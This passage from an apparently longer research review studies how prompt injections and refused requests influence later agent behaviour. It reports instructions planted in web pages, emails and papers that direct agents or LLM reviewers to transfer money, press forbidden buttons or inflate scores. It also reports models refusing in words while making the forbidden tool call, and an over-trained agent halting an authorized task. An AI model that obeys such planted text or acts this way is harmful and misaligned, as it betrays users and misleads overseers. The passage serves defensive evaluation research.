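If text and tool calls were completely separate, training a model to refuse in text would not change its calls. Nawal and colleagues tested this in a small pilot by fine-tuning each of their seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. The training data contained no tools. They then repeated the web-page test with different harmful requests, and also made harmless requests to summarize the same pages. Before training, the models called the tool for at least 95% of the harmless requests.

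| Model | Calls on harmful requests, before (%) | Calls on harmful requests, after (%) | Calls on harmless requests, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 89.9 | 28.4 | 95.9 |
| Hermes 3 8B | 84.5 | 29.7 | 94.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3 | 50.7 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2 | 28.0 | 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.6 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 44.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

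In the top three models, the training carried over to tool calls, and the models still made almost all of their harmless calls. Llama 3.2 3B lost about a fifth of its harmless calls. Granite and Mistral 7B scored perfectly on harmful requests because they stopped using the tool altogether, not because they recognized harm. Qwen had the opposite failure and produced repeated tool-call tokens.

The researchers also strengthened each model's text-refusal direction, which they had derived without tools, and compared the effect with that of a random direction. This reduced calls by 71 points in Mistral Nemo, 33 in Hermes and 6 in Llama 3.1 8B. These are the same three models in which the training carried over cleanly, and the order is the same. In Qwen, calls increased by 12 points. So refusing in text and withholding a call seem to use some of the same mechanisms in some models. But the pilot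 used one training recipe and one random seed, so the failures may reflect a poor recipe rather than a lack of shared mechanisms.

Even in the best case, Mistral Nemo still made the call for 28% of harmful requests. The pilot counted only calls, not written refusals. After training on written refusals, the model might well refuse in words in a larger share of the cases where it still makes the call. If so, a developer who checked only the text would overestimate the improvement.

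### From small open models to frontier agents

*Mind the GAP* shows that larger models can also refuse in words while making a forbidden tool call. The rates are much harder to generalize. In *Lumen-bench*, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 made no tool calls in 6,480 trials each. Gemini completed all 110 harmless control tasks, so an inability to use the tools doesn't explain its result. But the *Lumen-bench* requests were openly unethical and contained no jailbreaks, so the contrast with GPT-5.2's 79.3% doesn't show that the problem is solved in newer models.

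A model that makes no harmful calls with one set of tools may still make them with another. Claude Haiku 4.5, which made no calls in *Lumen-bench*, called the web-page tool for 21.3% of the harmful requests when Nawal and colleagues tested it. Fetching a page that the user has named probably looks more innocent than deleting evidence or rejecting candidates. Among the open models that Gupta and colleagues tested, size didn't reliably predict how often a model made unsafe calls. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen made them on 52% of the requests it had refused in chat, while the 7-billion-parameter Command R did so on 10%, partly because it rarely called tools at all.

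The explanations are even less certain for frontier agents. Experiments on activations need open weights, and Rodríguez and colleagues turned off reasoning wherever they could, whereas current agents usually reason before they act. A model that reasons could notice the contradiction before making the call, but Claude's trace about the credentials shows that it can also come up with an excuse. Rodríguez and colleagues can't tell which stage of training creates the gap, so there is little basis for predicting whether newer training methods reduce it.

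## Does an agent that resists a planted instruction do its own task as before?

A planted instruction may change how an agent does its own task even if the agent doesn't follow it. Most security tests can't detect this because they report only the attack success rate. By that measure, an attack fails whenever the agent ignores the planted instruction, even if the agent then abandons the user's task.

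The purchasing assistant in the invented supplier example might leak no prices but still stop before recommending a supplier, or fill its summary with warnings and leave out the delivery dates. It might request a quote for the wrong quantity, or skip the supplier's next email, which contains a discount. It might also do everything as before except judge the offer more harshly. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that instructions a model rejects shift its activations about as much as those it obeys, but finding out whether the user's task suffers requires observing the model's behavior.

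### Refusals with no clean run to compare

In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested an open-source framework for building agents, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model. In each of 14,560 runs, the agent had a harmless task that required reading something, such as a web page or an email, in which the researchers had planted an instruction. Most instructions called for an action, such as sending an email or transferring money, which the software logged without carrying out. A program then judged each run by fixed rules, and a language model judged it separately.

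| Outcome | Rule-based judge (%) | Language-model judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full success for the attacker | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Partial compliance | 2.0 | 7.3 |
| Neither | 92.4 | 87.4 |

According to the rule-based judge, 68.4% of all runs ended in an explicit refusal. In another 21.6%, the planted text reached the model but the run met no criterion for full or partial success.

The 68.4% comes from a rule that checks whether the agent's final answer resembles a refusal. The rule could match an agent that rejected the planted instruction and did the user's task, as well as one that rejected everything and stopped. *INFUSE* separates these two outcomes, but Ying and colleagues didn't measure whether the agent completed the task.

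We know even less about the 21.6%. In those runs, the agent may have ignored the planted text and done its task perfectly, or it may have left half the task undone. Ying and colleagues suggest reviewing these runs by hand, but a reviewer would also need to compare them with runs where the same document contains no planted instruction, which the study doesn't include.

The language-model judge counted 1,060 runs as partial compliance and the other judge counted 298, which suggests that a planted instruction can influence an agent even when the attack fails. The extra cases include incomplete tool calls, runs in which the agent's plan changed but the attack didn't succeed, and answers that quote the text the attacker wanted the agent to produce. An agent might quote that text to warn the user, so some of the "partial compliance" could be good behavior. Both judges also measured only movement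 towards the attacker's goal. If an agent treated a sender as suspicious and left her meeting out of the user's schedule, both would record a failed attack.

Planted text controlled what the agent wrote much more often than what it did. The language-model judge rated the attack fully successful in 35.7% of runs when the attacker wanted only certain output, compared with 2.5% when the attacker wanted an action. If this holds for ordinary work, side effects are more likely to appear in summaries and recommendations than in tool calls, which are what most security tests check.

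An attack that rarely succeeds can also disrupt the agent's own task. Openly telling the agent to disregard its other instructions succeeded in only 0.2% of text-based runs, while the same requests without that command succeeded in 5.5%. Perhaps the agent recognized attacks with the command more easily. If so, they may also have caused more refusals, which would suit an attacker who only wants to stop the agent from working.

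### The same task with and without an attacker

In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) ran each task both with and without an attacker. Their agents filled in web forms, such as correcting a billing record from entries on the page. One language model simulated the web pages, and another judged whether the agent had completed the task. The researchers tested a small model on 150 tasks, in its original form and at six stages of training. Each of these seven versions did every task three times without an attacker and three times against each of three attackers, which gave 9,449 usable pairs of clean and attacked runs.

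| | Attacked run succeeds (%) | Attacked run fails (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run succeeds | 48.9 | 29.1 |
| Clean run fails | 5.5 | 16.6 |

The attacker's influence on task success is the difference between the two success rates:

$$(48.9+5.5)-(48.9+29.1)=5.5-29.1=-23.6\text{ pp}$$

Hashmi and colleagues treat the 5.5% as run-to-run variation, meaning changes that would also occur between two clean runs. Their other results allow a rough check. Without an attacker, the original model succeeded in all three runs on 95 tasks and in none on 22, which leaves 33 tasks with mixed results. When three runs have mixed results, two of the three possible pairs disagree. Two clean runs of the same task therefore disagree with probability

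$$\frac{33}{150}\times\frac{2}{3}\approx 14.7\%$$

or about 7.3% in each direction. For the final trained version, which had 27 mixed tasks, the figure is 6.0% in each direction. Both are slightly above 5.5%, as we would expect if chance produces nearly all of the improvements and the attacker spoils a few of them. The check is rough because the clean runs used different random seeds, while each clean and attacked pair shared one. But the researchers' interpretation seems right, and chance can explain only a small part of the 29.1%.

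The remaining 23.6 points still don't measure the side effects of resisting, because the attacker was trying to make the task fail. In one attack, a planted notice told the agent to press a reset button that the user had forbidden. The original model pressed it and failed. The final trained version was shown the same notice for five actions, but it completed the form without pressing the button. The only failure in this example therefore came from obeying the notice. Hashmi and colleagues didn't record how often the agent obeyed or check whether the task was still possible after the page had changed.

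The average also includes runs with no planted instruction. The attackers could wait for a good moment, and they requested an injection in only 66.5% to 81.0% of runs, depending on the version. If the other runs were no different from clean ones, the whole effect came from about 75% of the runs and averaged about 31 points in those. Even in those runs, the simulator sometimes softened or dropped the request.

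In 13.4% of the pairs that went from success to failure, or about 4% of all pairs, the agent took the same actions in both runs and only its final message differed. In one example, after a planted warning, the agent clicked the submit button, the simulated page displayed a notice that the submission was blocked, and the agent told the user. The agent followed no malicious command, and its report may have been accurate. These pairs are the closest to cases where a resisted instruction makes the agent fail its task, but in this example the failure came from the page's response rather than a change in how the agent worked.

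Agents under attack also got stuck more often, reaching the 12-action limit in 13.0% to 17.3% of attacked runs, compared with 3.7% of clean runs. In the runs that reached the limit, they had usually filled in a field again or clicked something named in the planted text, so the increase includes some obedience as well as distraction.

Hashmi and colleagues distinguished resisting an attack from completing the task during training. When an attack named a target action, the agent received a reward of 1 for completing the task, 0 for failing it without taking that action, and −1 for failing it and taking the action. Reporting the evaluation results in the same three groups would have shown how often an agent resists the attack but still fails the task.

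### When almost every attack fails

A benchmark can score the attacker's goal and the user's goal separately. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) reports how often agents complete the user's task without an attack, how often they complete it under attack (called *utility under attack*), and how often the attack succeeds.

An agent can also complete the user's task and carry out the attacker's instruction in the same run. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks such as shopping, an undefended agent based on Google's Gemma completed 55.5% of tasks under attack, while 53.4% of attacks succeeded. The two rates add up to 108.9%, so the agent must have done both in at least 8.9% of runs. After training with RAISED, the attack success rate fell to 1.6%, and the agent still completed 55.5% of tasks.

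When few attacks succeed, these rates also show something about resisted injections. Write *U* for task completion without an attack, *U*ₐ for task completion under attack, and *A* for the attack success rate. Even if every successful attack ruined a task that the agent would otherwise have completed, successful attacks could explain a drop of at most *A* points. The rest must come from runs in which the attack failed:

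$$\text{loss in runs where the attack failed}\;\ge\;(U-U_a)-A$$

The table shows this applied to AgentDojo. PromptGuard 2 is a separate classifier that screens what the agent reads, while SecAlign++ and RAISED train the model itself to resist planted instructions.

| Agent | Tasks completed, no attack (%) | Tasks completed under attack (%) | Attack success rate (%) | Minimum loss where the attack failed (pp) |
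|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, undefended | 84.5 | 64.0 | 39.5 | None |
| Gemma, PromptGuard 2 | 84.5 | 42.9 | 16.1 | 25.5 |
| Gemma, SecAlign++ | 77.3 | 74.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Gemma, RAISED | 83.5 | 80.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Nemotron, undefended | 48.5 | 39.9 | 11.7 | None |
| Nemotron, PromptGuard 2 | 49.5 | 35.2 | 5.7 | 8.6 |
| Nemotron, SecAlign++ | 50.2 | 47.7 | 4.0 | None |
| Nemotron, RAISED | 50.2 | 46.4 | 0.5 | 3.3 |

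With the filter, Gemma lost at least 25.5 points in runs where the attack failed. It resisted more attacks than the undefended agent but completed far fewer of the user's tasks. The loss is the effect of a separate filter, so it isn't evidence of how a model behaves after its own refusal.

When the model itself had been trained to resist, the minimum loss was at most 3.3 points. Dhouib and colleagues report overall rates, not matched pairs, so chance or a different mix of tasks could produce losses this small. On AgentDyn, only one of the four trained agents shows such a loss (2.9 points, for Gemma with RAISED). These agents therefore seem to resist most attacks with little harm to the user's task, at least when the benchmark records only whether the task succeeded, which could miss a less useful summary or a harsher recommendation.

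### Acting as if the text were absent

The aim of RAISED is for the agent to behave as if the planted text weren't there. Dhouib and colleagues write the goal as

$$B_{\text{trained}}(\text{context with the injection})\equiv B_{\text{original}}(\text{clean context})$$

where *B* is the model's behavior for the rest of the run. The sign ≡ means that the user's task and the attacker's goal succeed equally often, separately and together.

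The researchers train an agent towards this goal using a frozen copy of the model. The copy invents tasks that require tools, solves them without interference, and then writes injections to insert into the tool results. The researchers record the probabilities the copy gave to each possible next token in the clean run. The model in training reads the same run, sometimes with the injections added, and learns to reproduce those probabilities either way.

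The equation compares the trained model under attack with the original model in a clean context because training can also damage clean behavior. On AgentDyn, undefended Gemma completed 61.7% of tasks without an attack, and even under attack it did better than Gemma with SecAlign++, which completed 45.6% without an attack and 46.2% under attack. Comparing only the last two figures would suggest that the planted text has no influence, and would miss the drop from 61.7%.

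Dhouib and colleagues found a likely reason in individual runs. During an authorized password change, the original model used its tools to look up a verification code and finished the job. A model trained to resist injections stopped and asked the user for the code, although the user had told it to complete the task alone. This run contained no planted instruction, so the failure came from training the model to distrust anything in a tool result that looks like guidance, rather than from the influence of refused text.

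Users may not want the agent to behave as if the text were absent. If the training worked perfectly, the agent would never warn anyone about an injection, because the clean run contained nothing to warn about. Under Anthropic's constitution, by contrast, Claude should take into account that an email contains instructions. In the supplier example, the recommendation would return to 60% no matter who had written the hidden line, so a dishonest supplier would lose nothing by trying. Developers could have separate software give the warning, so that the agent's work stays unchanged.

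### Scores that rise without changing the decision

A numerical score can reveal a small effect that a success rate might miss. Some researchers have hidden instructions in their papers to try to get a better score from any language model that reviews them. In tests of such instructions, the model usually writes an ordinary review with no refusal in it, so these studies cover instructions that a model ignored or partly followed.

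Three studies tested GPT-5 mini, and all found that general requests for a good review or hidden persuasion had small effects. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) had the model review 1,441 machine learning papers with and without a hidden instruction to be positive and mention no negatives. The instruction raised its average rating from 6.86 to 7.21 out of 10. *When Reject Turns into Accept* (Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 kinds of hidden text, with papers scored out of 35. Two kinds raised the model's average score by 1.84 and 1.60 points, but none of the 15 changed the share of papers it accepted. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports results for papers from one conference that the model had originally scored below 8, the study's threshold for acceptance. The model gave 20.2% of these papers a higher score, but only 8.0%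 reached 8.

Zhu and colleagues found that the hidden instruction hardly changed how often the reviews raised each topic. On a measure that is 0 when two distributions are identical, reviews written with and without the instruction differed by 0.0003 for strengths and 0.0010 for weaknesses, while the model's reviews differed from human ones by 0.031 and 0.043. The model gave higher scores but still listed the same kinds of weaknesses, even though the instruction told it to mention none.

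That combination is plausible. The scale for most of these papers had no 7, so the next score above 6 was 8. If every change was a rise of two points, only about one review in six changed, and an average over all reviews would barely show it. The topic measure also does not capture tone, because a complaint about too few experiments counts the same whether the reviewer calls it minor or fatal.

More specific hidden instructions had a stronger effect. When instructed to give the top score, GPT-5 mini gave a 10 in 30% of reviews, and the older GPT-4o mini did so in 57%. In another test, where the hidden text instructed them to give a single weakness, GPT-5 mini complied in 30% of reviews and GPT-4o mini in 81%. A model can therefore resist a general request and still follow a specific one.

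Hidden text can also lower a score. The next table shows selected results from Sahoo and colleagues, who counted a paper as accepted if it scored above 20 out of 35. The disguised requests for high marks differed between models.

| Model | Hidden text | Average change in score (out of 35) | Change in papers accepted (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 22B | Disguised request | +13.95 | +85.1 |
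| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Disguised request | +2.54 | +13.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | Disguised request | +1.84 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 | Disguised request | +0.34 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claim that others approve | −0.66 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | Claim that others approve | −0.89 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 | Claim that others approve | −0.96 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Claim that others approve | −3.95 | −8.9 |
| Falcon 3 10B | Claim that others approve | −4.07 | −19.6 |

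The figures for the five commercial models come from only 50 papers, 15 of them blank conference templates. The last column shows net change, so a zero could mean that one paper gained cancelled one lost. The falls of less than a point might be chance, although they occurred in three models for the same kind of text. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that the models treat unsupported praise as irrelevant or incoherent. If so, an author who hides such text gets a worse review from a model that never mentions finding it.

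The study's main measure of vulnerability counts every fall in score as zero. Its formal definition also treats a reviewer that refuses to produce a review as having given the original score. This is reasonable for measuring how much authors can gain by cheating, but it doesn't work for measuring influence, since a refusal to review is about the largest change that hidden text could cause.

Li and colleagues tested 12 models with a short hidden instruction to be positive. The table covers NeurIPS 2022 papers, which reviewers can score with any whole number from 1 to 10, so a score can rise without reaching 8. The table leaves out Llama 3.3 70B, which gave only about 20 papers a score below 8.

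| Model | Papers first scored below 8 (%) | Of these, score rose (%) | Reached 8 (%) | Fewer weaknesses listed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 28.0 | 96.4 | 94.1 | 35.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.3 | 78.6 | 63.3 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 29.3 | 78.4 | 68.2 | 26.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7 | 77.1 | 68.6 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.3 | 74.2 | 65.4 | 49.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.7 | 55.0 | 52.8 | 24.7 |
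| Qwen3 235B | 48.3 | 44.8 | 44.1 | 35.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 99.7 | 22.1 | 0.0 | 34.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.3 | 20.2 | 8.0 | 34.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.3 | 13.0 | 0.3 | 29.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.7 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 37.5 |

GPT-5.4 mini raised its score for more than a fifth of these papers but raised none of them to 8, so it would appear completely resistant in a test that counted only changed decisions.

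But some scores would rise if the model simply reviewed the same paper again. The researchers picked papers with low first scores, which makes chance rises more likely, and they don't report how many scores fell. Chance can't plausibly explain the Gemini results, but it might explain much of Claude Haiku 4.5's 10.0%.

The last column needs even more caution. Li and colleagues conclude that a model can keep its score and still soften its criticism, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as an example. But Claude's reviews listed fewer weaknesses about as often as GPT-4o mini's did, even though Claude's scores rarely rose and GPT-4o mini's almost always did. The number of weaknesses probably varies between reviews of the same paper anyway. If a second review of a clean paper changed that number two-thirds of the time, with rises and falls equally likely, a third of reviews would list fewer weaknesses without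 any hidden text. Reviewing each clean paper twice would show how often the number falls by chance.

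## How can an evaluation measure influence that a refusal rate misses?

An evaluation of influence needs both clean runs and a record of how often the agent obeyed. Ying and colleagues had no clean runs of their DeepSeek agent, and Hashmi and colleagues had clean runs in *AdvSim2Real* but no record of how often the agent obeyed. The evaluator runs the same later task many times, after the refused text and after several controls, and compares the results with a limit set beforehand.

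### Fix the later task

The evaluator first designs the later task, which comes at the end of the conversation. It needs an outcome that software or a judge can record, such as which supplier the assistant recommends. The task's wording, the system prompt, the tools and any turns in between must be the same in every condition.

The model must also stay the same throughout the experiment, which is hard to guarantee with a commercial service. Eight of the nine model names that Jordan used don't refer to a fixed version, so a provider could replace the model partway through. If the evaluator alternates between conditions instead of finishing one before starting the next, such a change affects all of them about equally.

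An evaluation should record each run's output, reasoning trace if there is one, tool calls, and final task state. Software can log the last two. Scoring the outputs often requires a judge model, and its input should exclude the refused text, which could influence the judge as well.

Disputed verdicts can also skew the comparison between conditions. On the benchmark requests, Jordan's judges disagreed on 18.3% of the replies to direct requests and 11.1% of the replies that followed an earlier turn. Dropping the disputed replies would have removed a larger share of the data from the direct condition than from the others. Jordan avoided this by counting them as noncompliant.

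### What each control isolates

The evaluator runs the later task after the refused text and its refusal, and again after each opening in this table. Jordan's experiment used the first three.

| What comes before the later task | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole effect of the refused exchange, including the effect of having any earlier turn |
| A benign question that the model answers | What the refused exchange adds to a conversation already under way |
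| A refused request on another topic | What this request adds to the effect of having just refused something |
| Neutral filler of the same length | The effect of the content, with length and position equal |
| The refused text with an ordinary reply instead of the refusal | The part of the effect that runs through the refusal |

A benign question on another topic is worth adding, because it separates a change of subject from a refusal.

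Neutral text can have an effect of its own, as Jordan's benign questions did. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages shift a model's later judgments, used a "neutral" history of 50 yes-or-no judgments about other items, half of them yes and half no. It later replaced these with factual questions, such as the capital of France. On 21 code-review items, the factual questions shifted GPT-4.1 Nano's answers about a quarter as much as the balanced judgments had, and a Llama model's about two-fifths as much. The balanced judgments had therefore been shifting the answers, which without the second control would have looked like the effect of any long conversation.

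Removing text also shortens the context, a separate problem that length-matched filler addresses. Li and colleagues replaced a model's earlier replies with either a single "Acknowledged" or the same word repeated to match the original reply's word count. Across 264 conversations, scores rose by 0.069 with the short replacement and 0.068 with the long one. The interval for the difference runs from −0.039 to 0.035, so length could still account for about half of the improvement. The replacements were also matched by words instead of tokens, and the token counts differed substantially.

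The last control is hard to write for a direct request, because an ordinary reply can look like the assistant agreed to it. One option is to follow both the refused request and its neutral replacement with a notice that the connection failed before the assistant could answer. The notice may have some effect, but the same notice appears in both conditions.

### The noise floor

Two batches of identical runs will give different results. The evaluator can measure this *noise floor* by running a clean condition twice and comparing the two batches.

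*WatchPoint* (2026), a study of coding agents, includes an accidental comparison of runs made under identical conditions. Two of its configurations differed only in a simulated user who stepped in after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts had the same setup. Even at temperature zero, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one configuration and failed in the other. One project's pass rate was 30% in one configuration and zero in the other.

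Changes of this kind partly cancel. Let *a* be the share of tasks that go from success to failure and *b* the share that go from failure to success. Then

$$\text{net change}=b-a,\qquad \text{churn}=a+b$$

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared two compressed versions of a model on 1,000 maths problems. From one version to the other, 9.1% of the answers changed from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. Accuracy differed by only 0.6 points, although 17.7% of the answers changed between right and wrong.

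If chance alone causes the flips, and they are independent, the net change over *n* tasks has a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{a+b}{n}}$$

If 11.5% of tasks change outcome between two clean runs (the churn), the difference in success rate between those runs has a standard deviation of 1.1 points for 980 tasks but 7.6 points for 20. A small evaluation can therefore show a large difference even when the refused text has no effect. Refused text could also spoil some tasks and improve just as many others, leaving the average unchanged. To detect this, the evaluator compares the churn between clean runs and refused-text runs with the churn between two batches of clean runs.

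One pair of clean batches gives only a rough idea of the floor. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026), a study of web agents, warns against setting a 2.2-point effect beside a measured floor of 2.23 points, since each figure is a single draw from a random process. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), one estimated effect went from +23.3 points to −9.3 when the same experiment was repeated. That paper's rule is to report a difference Δ only if

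$$|\Delta|>s+\tau$$

where *s* is the spread between repeated runs and τ is an additional threshold. It labels any result from a single run "unreplicated".

Identical reruns can also make the noise floor look too low. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026), only 0.7% to 2.7% of outcomes ever changed between reruns, and small perturbations caused more variation than rerunning did. An evaluator should therefore also compare two harmless wordings of the neutral text. If a sentence about office hours and a sentence about parking lead to recommendation rates four points apart, a four-point shift after a hidden instruction is weak evidence that the instruction influenced the model.

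How the evaluator picked the tasks also matters. A model that refused a request once during screening may well answer it the next time, with nothing else changed. An evaluator who compared new runs with the screening result would mistake this for an effect. Jordan chose requests that Opus 5 had sometimes refused, but measured the direct answers again for the main comparison. Li and colleagues had a similar problem because they edited conversations that had gone badly. In 40 of these, they compared the edited version with a fresh, unedited replay. Replacing one earlier reply still raised the score by 0.085 on average (95% interval 0.027 to 0.154), so the improvement wasn't due only to chance differences between runs.

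### Measuring influence with probabilities

Counting outcomes is slow because each run gives only one result. If the evaluator has access to the model's token probabilities, a single pair of contexts can reveal a difference. Lorup (2026), in *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels*, developed such a test on a model with 7 billion parameters. The model plays two roles. A proposer reasons privately and makes a public statement, and then a verifier does the same. Lorup measured whether the proposer's private reasoning influences what the verifier writes.

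The test starts from a recorded exchange. Lorup replaces the private block *X* with a block *X*′ from another exchange, and leaves the public statement *P* and the verifier's later text *T* exactly as they were. The model then computes how improbable *T* is in each context *C*:

$$\ell(C,T)=-\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i=1}^{|T|}\log p(t_i\mid C,t_{<i})$$

This is the mean negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the text is less probable. The influence is the change

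$$\Delta=\ell([X',P],T)-\ell([X,P],T)$$

where both contexts also contain the original problem. A positive Δ means that the verifier's text was more probable after the real private block than after the replacement.

Lorup compared two versions of the model, one in which the verifier can read the private block and one in which a mask prevents this. Two simpler tests were much worse at distinguishing them.

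| Test | Verifier can read the block (%) | Mask blocks direct reading (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier repeats strings planted in the block | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The verifier's text shares short phrases with the block | 64.0 | 54.0 |
| The likelihood test finds influence | 54.4 | 13.6 |

The verifier never repeated the planted strings, even when it could read them. An attack success rate has the same weakness as the planted-string test, since it also depends on one conspicuous act that a model may decline. The phrase test failed because two roles working on the same problem write many of the same phrases even without influencing each other, and matches remained after Lorup excluded phrases from the prompt and earlier public statements.

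The average Δ was 0.068 in the version without the mask, which means each token became about 7% more probable. The percentages depend on how large a Δ counts as influence. Lorup defines the rate as the share of cases with any positive Δ, but the first results appear to use the 0.05 threshold from the later experiments. The threshold matters because without one, changes in random directions alone would give a rate of about 50%.

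An early version of the test had an error that any similar evaluation could repeat. The replacement blocks were longer or shorter than the originals, which shifted every later token. The model encodes how far apart tokens are, so changing the distance to the original problem can change its probabilities even if it never reads the replaced block. Lorup fixed this by using only replacements with the same number of tokens as the originals. In the masked version, the influence of the verifier's private block on the proposer's next turn then fell from 5.1% to 2.0%. The influence in the main direction, from proposer to verifier, was 22.2% before the fix and 25.3% after, so the position error doesn't explain it.

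The private block can influence a verifier that can't read it because the verifier reads the public statement, and the model computed that statement's activations while it could still read the private block. The activations therefore differ between the two contexts even though the statement's words are identical. When Lorup also blocked the path from the private block to the public statement, Δ was exactly zero in all 13,734 comparisons. The design partly guarantees this result, since nothing else connects the private block to the verifier, but it confirms the route. Ding similarly found that a withdrawn date reached the answer through the text after it.

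If the test were applied to a refusal, *X* would be the refused request, *X*′ a harmless request with the same number of tokens, *P* the refusal, and *T* the model's later answer. The refusal, such as "I can't help with that," has to be general enough to follow either request.

The test has a limit that comes from its mathematics. If *T* is a sample of what the model writes after *X*, then on average

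$$E\big[\log p(T\mid X,P)-\log p(T\mid X',P)\big]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\ge 0$$

where *D*ᴷᴸ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The average is positive whenever the two contexts lead to different probabilities, whatever the difference is. It therefore can't show whether a refused request made the model more cautious or less, or whether anyone would notice. For that, the evaluator can score fixed answers, such as the names of two suppliers, and see which becomes more probable.

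Lorup's numbers shouldn't be applied to other systems. They come from one unusual 7-billion-parameter model, and the follow-up used three versions of it from the same line of training. Even across these versions, the main rate ranged from 23.6% to 39.3% at the 0.05 threshold. None of the experiments involves a refusal. The method also needs a model that will score text it didn't just write, which in practice usually means an open-weight model.

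### Reversing the cue

An evaluation that pushes a model in only one direction can give a misleading result. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, asked five families of models to choose between two options, such as which of two groups of people to save. They tested each choice with no cue, with a cue towards option A, and with the same cue towards option B. Most cues were single sentences, such as a user's stated preference.

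On average, adding a cue changed how often a model chose an option by 12.3 to 17.7 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Two runs of the version without a cue differed by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points.

The average hides what happened in individual cases. When choosing between young and old people, GPT-5.2 saved the young in 57.2% of cases without a cue. When the user preferred to save the young, this rose to 89.6%. When the user preferred to save the old, it also rose, to 69.9%. Ten rewordings of the cue gave the same pattern. Write *f*₀, *f*ᴬ and *f*ᴮ for the rate of choosing A without a cue, with a cue towards A and with a cue towards B. The three rates separate two effects:

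$$\text{common}=\frac{f_A+f_B}{2}-f_0,\qquad \text{directional}=\frac{f_A-f_B}{2}$$

For GPT-5.2, the common effect is about 22.5 points and the directional effect about 10. Mentioning a user preference for either group made the model favor the young, and which group the user preferred mattered less. The model would have seemed very obedient if the test had included only the preference for the young, and defiant if it had included only the opposite preference.

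Such reversals were fairly common on two of the three benchmarks, where 17.7% and 10.5% of the significant effects went against the cue, but almost none did on the third. Models that seemed impartial without a cue often responded unequally to cues in the two directions (44.4% and 39.3% of cases on the first two benchmarks, 8.8% on the third). Pooling the benchmarks can also hide a pattern. Models with a strong initial preference were easier to push away from it on two benchmarks (correlations of −0.37 and −0.36) and easier to push further towards it on the other (+0.26), but the pooled correlation was −0.05.

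The models refused nothing here, and some cues, such as a user's wishes, are reasonable to consider. But the same design is easy to apply to planted instructions. In the supplier example, an evaluator would put the hidden line in one supplier's email, then in a rival's instead. The effect is directional if the assistant becomes less likely to recommend whichever supplier's email contains the line. The effect is common if the assistant recommends the first supplier less often in both cases, perhaps because it now declines to choose. The invented train-ticket experiment, which compares requests naming Lyon and Porto, measures only a directional effect. Adding runs with no forgery request would reveal any common effect.

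### Why "no significant difference" isn't "no influence"

Suppose an evaluator does 100 runs after refused text and 100 after neutral text, and the agent completes its task in 30% of each. The difference is zero, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −12.7 to 12.7 percentage points. The evaluator would be wrong to report that the refused text had no influence, because the test can't rule out an effect as large as the 12-point drop in the supplier example.

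The number of runs needed depends on the claim. To detect a change from *p*₁ to *p*₂ with a two-sided test, each condition needs

$$n=\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta}}{p_1-p_2}\right)^2$$

runs, according to Zarathu's *2 sided equality*, an online calculator. Here α is the accepted risk of a false alarm, β is the risk of missing a real change, and each *z* is the matching point on the normal curve. For a change from 30% to 40%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection,

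$$n=(0.21+0.24)\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{0.10}\right)^2\approx 350$$

Showing that a rate hardly moved takes a different procedure, called an equivalence test. The evaluator first declares a margin δ, the smallest change that would matter. One test then has to reject a rise of δ or more, and another has to reject a fall of δ or more. This is the same as requiring the 90% interval for the difference to lie entirely between −δ and +δ. If the true rate is 30% in both conditions, Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Compare 2 Proportions* gives, for a margin of 5 points and the same 80% chance of success,

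$$n=2(0.3)(0.7)\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta/2}}{\delta}\right)^2=0.42\left(\frac{1.645+1.282}{0.05}\right)^2\approx 1{,}440$$

Showing that the refused text had little effect thus takes about four times as many runs as detecting a ten-point change, mostly because the five-point margin is half as wide. The figure of 1,440 runs per condition is the best case, in which the text has no effect at all. If the text actually raises the rate from 30% to 32%, only three points of the margin are left, and the formula gives about 4,070 runs per condition.

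Singh uses a smaller power term, which would give about 1,040 runs here. But both tests have to succeed, according to NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, and with 1,040 runs both would succeed only about 60% of the time.

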